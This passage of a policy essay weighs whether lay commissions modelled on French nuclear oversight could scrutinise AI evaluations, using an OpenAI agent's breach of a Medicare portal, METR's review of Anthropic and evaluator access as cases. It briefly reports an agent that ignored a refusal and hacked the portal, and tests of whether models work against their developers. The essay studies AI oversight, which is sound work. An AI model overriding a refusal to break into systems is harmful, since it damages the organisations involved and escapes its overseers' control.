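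The wording of the duty also matters. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. A company could plausibly make that argument under the French rule, which requires notice "as soon as possible". A 72-hour limit would make it much harder. New York's law wouldn't have helped here in any case, because it requires companies to report to the state, not to the Australian government.

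A deadline would not have made the government faster either. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The agency also has trouble meeting its own deadlines. It reported 165 serious data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Australia is considering compulsory reports of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Any such law should probably name the office that receives the reports.

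A lay body should also have been notified, but only after 15 September, nine days before the public announcement. Telling fifty members about an open security hole while the portal was still online would have been a bad idea. In those nine days, Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would seek an agreement with OpenAI that it wouldn't publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. He may have had good reasons, since checks were still under way. But a company and a government can both prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, and that would be harder if a lay body already knew about it.

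### A second expert opinion

Expert review already works in AI to some extent. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the use of AI to speed up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with problems including its sample size and framing. This objection is similar to GSIEN's at Fessenheim, that EDF had checked too few welds, and a lay member can understand it and repeat it to the company.

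For such a study, a French commission needs experts from outside the industry, some money and the operator's files. AI has such experts, but there are few of them, and the companies compete with other employers to hire them. Evaluators have to negotiate access to the files. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

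A lay body couldn't fill those gaps, since it would presumably see less than METR, but it could choose the question and the expert. At present the company chooses both, or agrees on them with the evaluator, and sometimes also pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly funds the work of the consultancy Accenture. The Bure committee, by contrast, wrote the specification for its own study. An AI equivalent could ask whether a company's tests are good enough to support its decision to release a model.

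Cost would limit what work the lay body could pay for. Placing a team inside a company for four months would cost far more than the €38,500 that GSIEN received. A critical reading of a published risk report is more realistic, and because the report is public, the expert could do it without accepting the company's conditions.

### Watching the tests

This is probably the hardest function to copy. Observers at a French inspection follow a public inspector whom the operator can't turn away.

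Most AI evaluators are invited in by the company they evaluate. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't pick its examiners. The AI Office could send in evaluators under its own powers, and an arrangement for lay observers would make more sense if it did.

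Lay observers would also have little to watch during an AI evaluation. A model may answer thousands of questions overnight with nobody present. An observer would mostly have seen screens when two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit worked on site after the Hugging Face attack. They had six days and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones.

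Attending the meetings around the tests would be more useful. When evaluators tell a company what they found, somebody without technical training can often tell whether the company answers the point or changes the subject. A lay observer could also listen to the argument over redactions and report whether the company gave reasons for each one. But members would hear confidential information, and no company is likely to admit fifty people. One or two observers, bound by the same confidentiality rules as the evaluators, might be acceptable.

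Evaluators at OpenAI work under restrictions on what they can publish. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and a lay body could count these refusals.

### Questions answered in public

Commissions can question an operator regularly because it attends their meetings, and the safety authority normally publishes its reasons for a decision. AI companies publish risk reports, but a reader who finds a gap in one has no right to a reply. The AI Office received the companies' answers to its first questions and was still analysing them in November.

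Parliaments have done better. Kwon travelled from the United States to answer an Australian committee's questions, and conceded that OpenAI's response to the Medicare breach "was not good enough". A senator's request led the minister to publish almost 100 pages of correspondence. Both are more than most French commissions have obtained from an operator in one sitting, and a purely advisory lay body couldn't have forced either.

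A lay body's advantage would be that it could keep following an issue, whereas a parliamentary committee investigates after a scandal and then turns to something else. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that informing people early was better, even with partial information. Somebody should ask in June 2027 how quickly OpenAI reported its next ten incidents. A lay body could schedule that question now and publish the answer, or report that it received none.

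For this to work, a named person at the company has to attend, and each question has to stay on a public list until somebody answers it. Otherwise, the company can acknowledge a question instead of answering it, as the French experience with the question about last-resort generators suggests.

### Explaining the results

French commissions are most useful to their neighbours when they have something practical to explain, such as when to take an iodine tablet. People who live near a reactor also know roughly which of them are affected. An advisory body on AI evaluation would have no such defined public, because hundreds of millions of people use the models, and it would have no comparable protective measure to explain.

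Much still needs explaining. After the Medicare breach, the prime minister called the incident "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy stressed that its impact was relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The two statements are compatible, since an agent had ignored a refusal but had apparently reached nothing sensitive. But someone who heard only the first would have understood the incident quite differently from someone who heard only the second.

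Journalists can explain this as well as a lay body could, and they already have readers. A café evening about a power station attracts 20 people, and one about AI evaluation would probably attract fewer. The lay body might do more good by talking to organisations that AI agents could break into. By the time of Kwon's hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 such organisations about incidents. A small hospital needs to know where such a warning will arrive and what to ask when it does.

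### What a lay body should ask about

A lay advisory body could start with the choice of risks to test, which isn't purely technical. EU law requires providers of the most advanced models to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. OpenAI's four assessments, as ITPro describes them, are mainly about whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards and tests would catch it. That's a sensible priority after the summer's incidents, but a trade unionist or a parent might want to know who outside the company is testing for manipulation. The company's own experts have no particular reason to raise the subject.

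A lay body could ask similar questions about thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a developer says it will add protections or stop. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but an engineer has no better claim than a nurse to decide how much of that risk the public should accept. The body could ask each company which test result would make it withhold a model, because a company that refuses to name one in advance can too easily decide afterwards that the result it got was fine. ANCCLI spent years asking for the equivalent limits on a reactor's life, with limited success, so a quick answer is unlikely.

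Checking promised corrections is the most suitable task of the three. Members can compare a September promise with a November agreement without understanding how a model works. Researchers noticed within a day that OpenAI's assessors lacked the access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. They noticed partly because the promise was recent and famous. A less prominent promise, such as one to change how a company monitors its agents, is easier to forget.

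AI has no published equivalent of the French follow-up letters. A lay body could keep its own list of the corrections a company has promised, with the date of each promise, the person responsible and the evidence that the company has kept it. Keeping the list wouldn't require an expert, though checking the evidence sometimes would. The evaluators could keep the list too, but a permanent body would still be there after Apollo's four-month assignment ended, or if METR lost its access because the relationship broke down.

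### Objections

The French base a commission's membership on the nuclear site's neighbours, but the people an AI model affects could be anywhere, as Services Australia discovered. A direct copy, such as a committee of mayors from around OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, would therefore not work. The problem matters less for a national or European body, which would resemble the French High Committee, HCTISN, more than a local commission. Seats could go to hospitals, local government, unions, consumer groups and the people who run software platforms, since a rogue agent could harm any of them. But these members would have no voters to answer to, and whoever chose them would gain power, a risk that the French rules on the council president's appointments illustrate.

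Speed is a more practical problem. A French safety review takes years, while Anthropic alone published risk reports in February and August 2026. If the body met only twice a year, a model could be announced and replaced between meetings. It could delegate urgent questions to a small bureau, as commissions do, but volunteers still couldn't review every release. They would do better to follow what outlasts a model, such as the company's thresholds, its rules for evaluators and its unfinished corrections. The body would then rarely influence whether a particular model came out on time.

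Some test details are dangerous to publish. A list of the questions about a pathogen that a model answered too well, for example, could help a malicious reader. Lay members need to know only which danger the evaluators tested, who did the testing, what they concluded and how much they had to leave out. METR's table of redacted evidence is a decent example to follow. It also suggests that protecting the public is only one of companies' reasons for redacting, since Anthropic's stated reason was that competitors might benefit. A faster competitor could be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, and an outsider can't easily tell which concern led to a redaction. A company should therefore have to say which concern justifies each redaction.

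Critics could also say that lay people can't judge evaluations that experts find difficult. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that researchers hadn't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that testing several agents together was "a mess". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, admitted that there weren't good methods for overseeing groups of agents. If so, a lay body shouldn't try to grade the tests. But the experts' uncertainty is also a reason for somebody to ask, in plain language, how far a reassuring result can be trusted. A specialist who works with the same methods every day may stop mentioning their limits. The body would need at least one technical adviser to tell its members when an answer was nonsense, and many French commissions don't have one.

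The hardest objection is capture, where members come to see things as the company does. AI evaluators already face this risk. Accenture evaluates Anthropic while running a joint business group with it, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Lay members would learn about AI from the companies and from evaluators who depend on the companies for access. French commissions still have the same weakness after twenty years of legislation.

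A lay advisory body could take some simple precautions to protect its independence. Members could declare their interests, including shares, and serve for limited terms. A levy on developers could fund the body, provided the government collected it. Members could also hear regularly from critics who have refused to work with the companies. These precautions would not guarantee independence, but the rules for French commissions lack most of them, so a new body could start with better rules.

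### Two advisory bodies that already exist

The ethics committee of West Midlands Police, in England, is a useful test of some of these arguments. The force and the region's police and crime commissioner set it up in 2019 to advise on data-science projects, including tools that predict crime. Its members come from outside the force and include specialists, so, like a French commission, it is a lay body only in a loose sense. It publishes its papers and minutes, and the police decide what to do with its advice.

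The committee's best-known case concerned a tool meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or a knife. In 2020 the developers told the committee that they had defined the training data incorrectly. After the correction, the tool was much less accurate than they had claimed. The committee opposed further work on it in that form, and the police stopped developing it.

The committee did not find the error, and the police might well have abandoned a tool that didn't work even if nobody had asked them to. The public papers are stronger evidence of the committee's value, because without them the failure of an expensive project could have remained unknown outside the force.

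The committee also has advantages that a body following OpenAI would lack, because it deals with one police force, whose area is known, and can see a proposal before officers use the tool. A lay committee might therefore be easier to attach to a public agency that buys or uses AI than to a company that develops it. Services Australia could benefit from one, since auditors found that none of the privacy assessments they examined there had included public consultation, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Such a committee could ask what an AI system was for and who could appeal against it, but it would see little of how the developer had tested the underlying model.

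The European Union already has a body closer to the developers, the AI Act Advisory Forum. It brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, with a co-chair from each side, and the AI Office reports to it on enforcement and incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members adopted rules of procedure and discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. It also reports an open letter from several civil society groups who want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about their own evaluations.

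The forum could take on some of the French commissions' functions without waiting for a new institution. For example, it could ask the AI Office for a yearly list of incidents and of the corrections each company had promised. At the end of November the forum was still choosing its subjects, so it has no record to judge yet.
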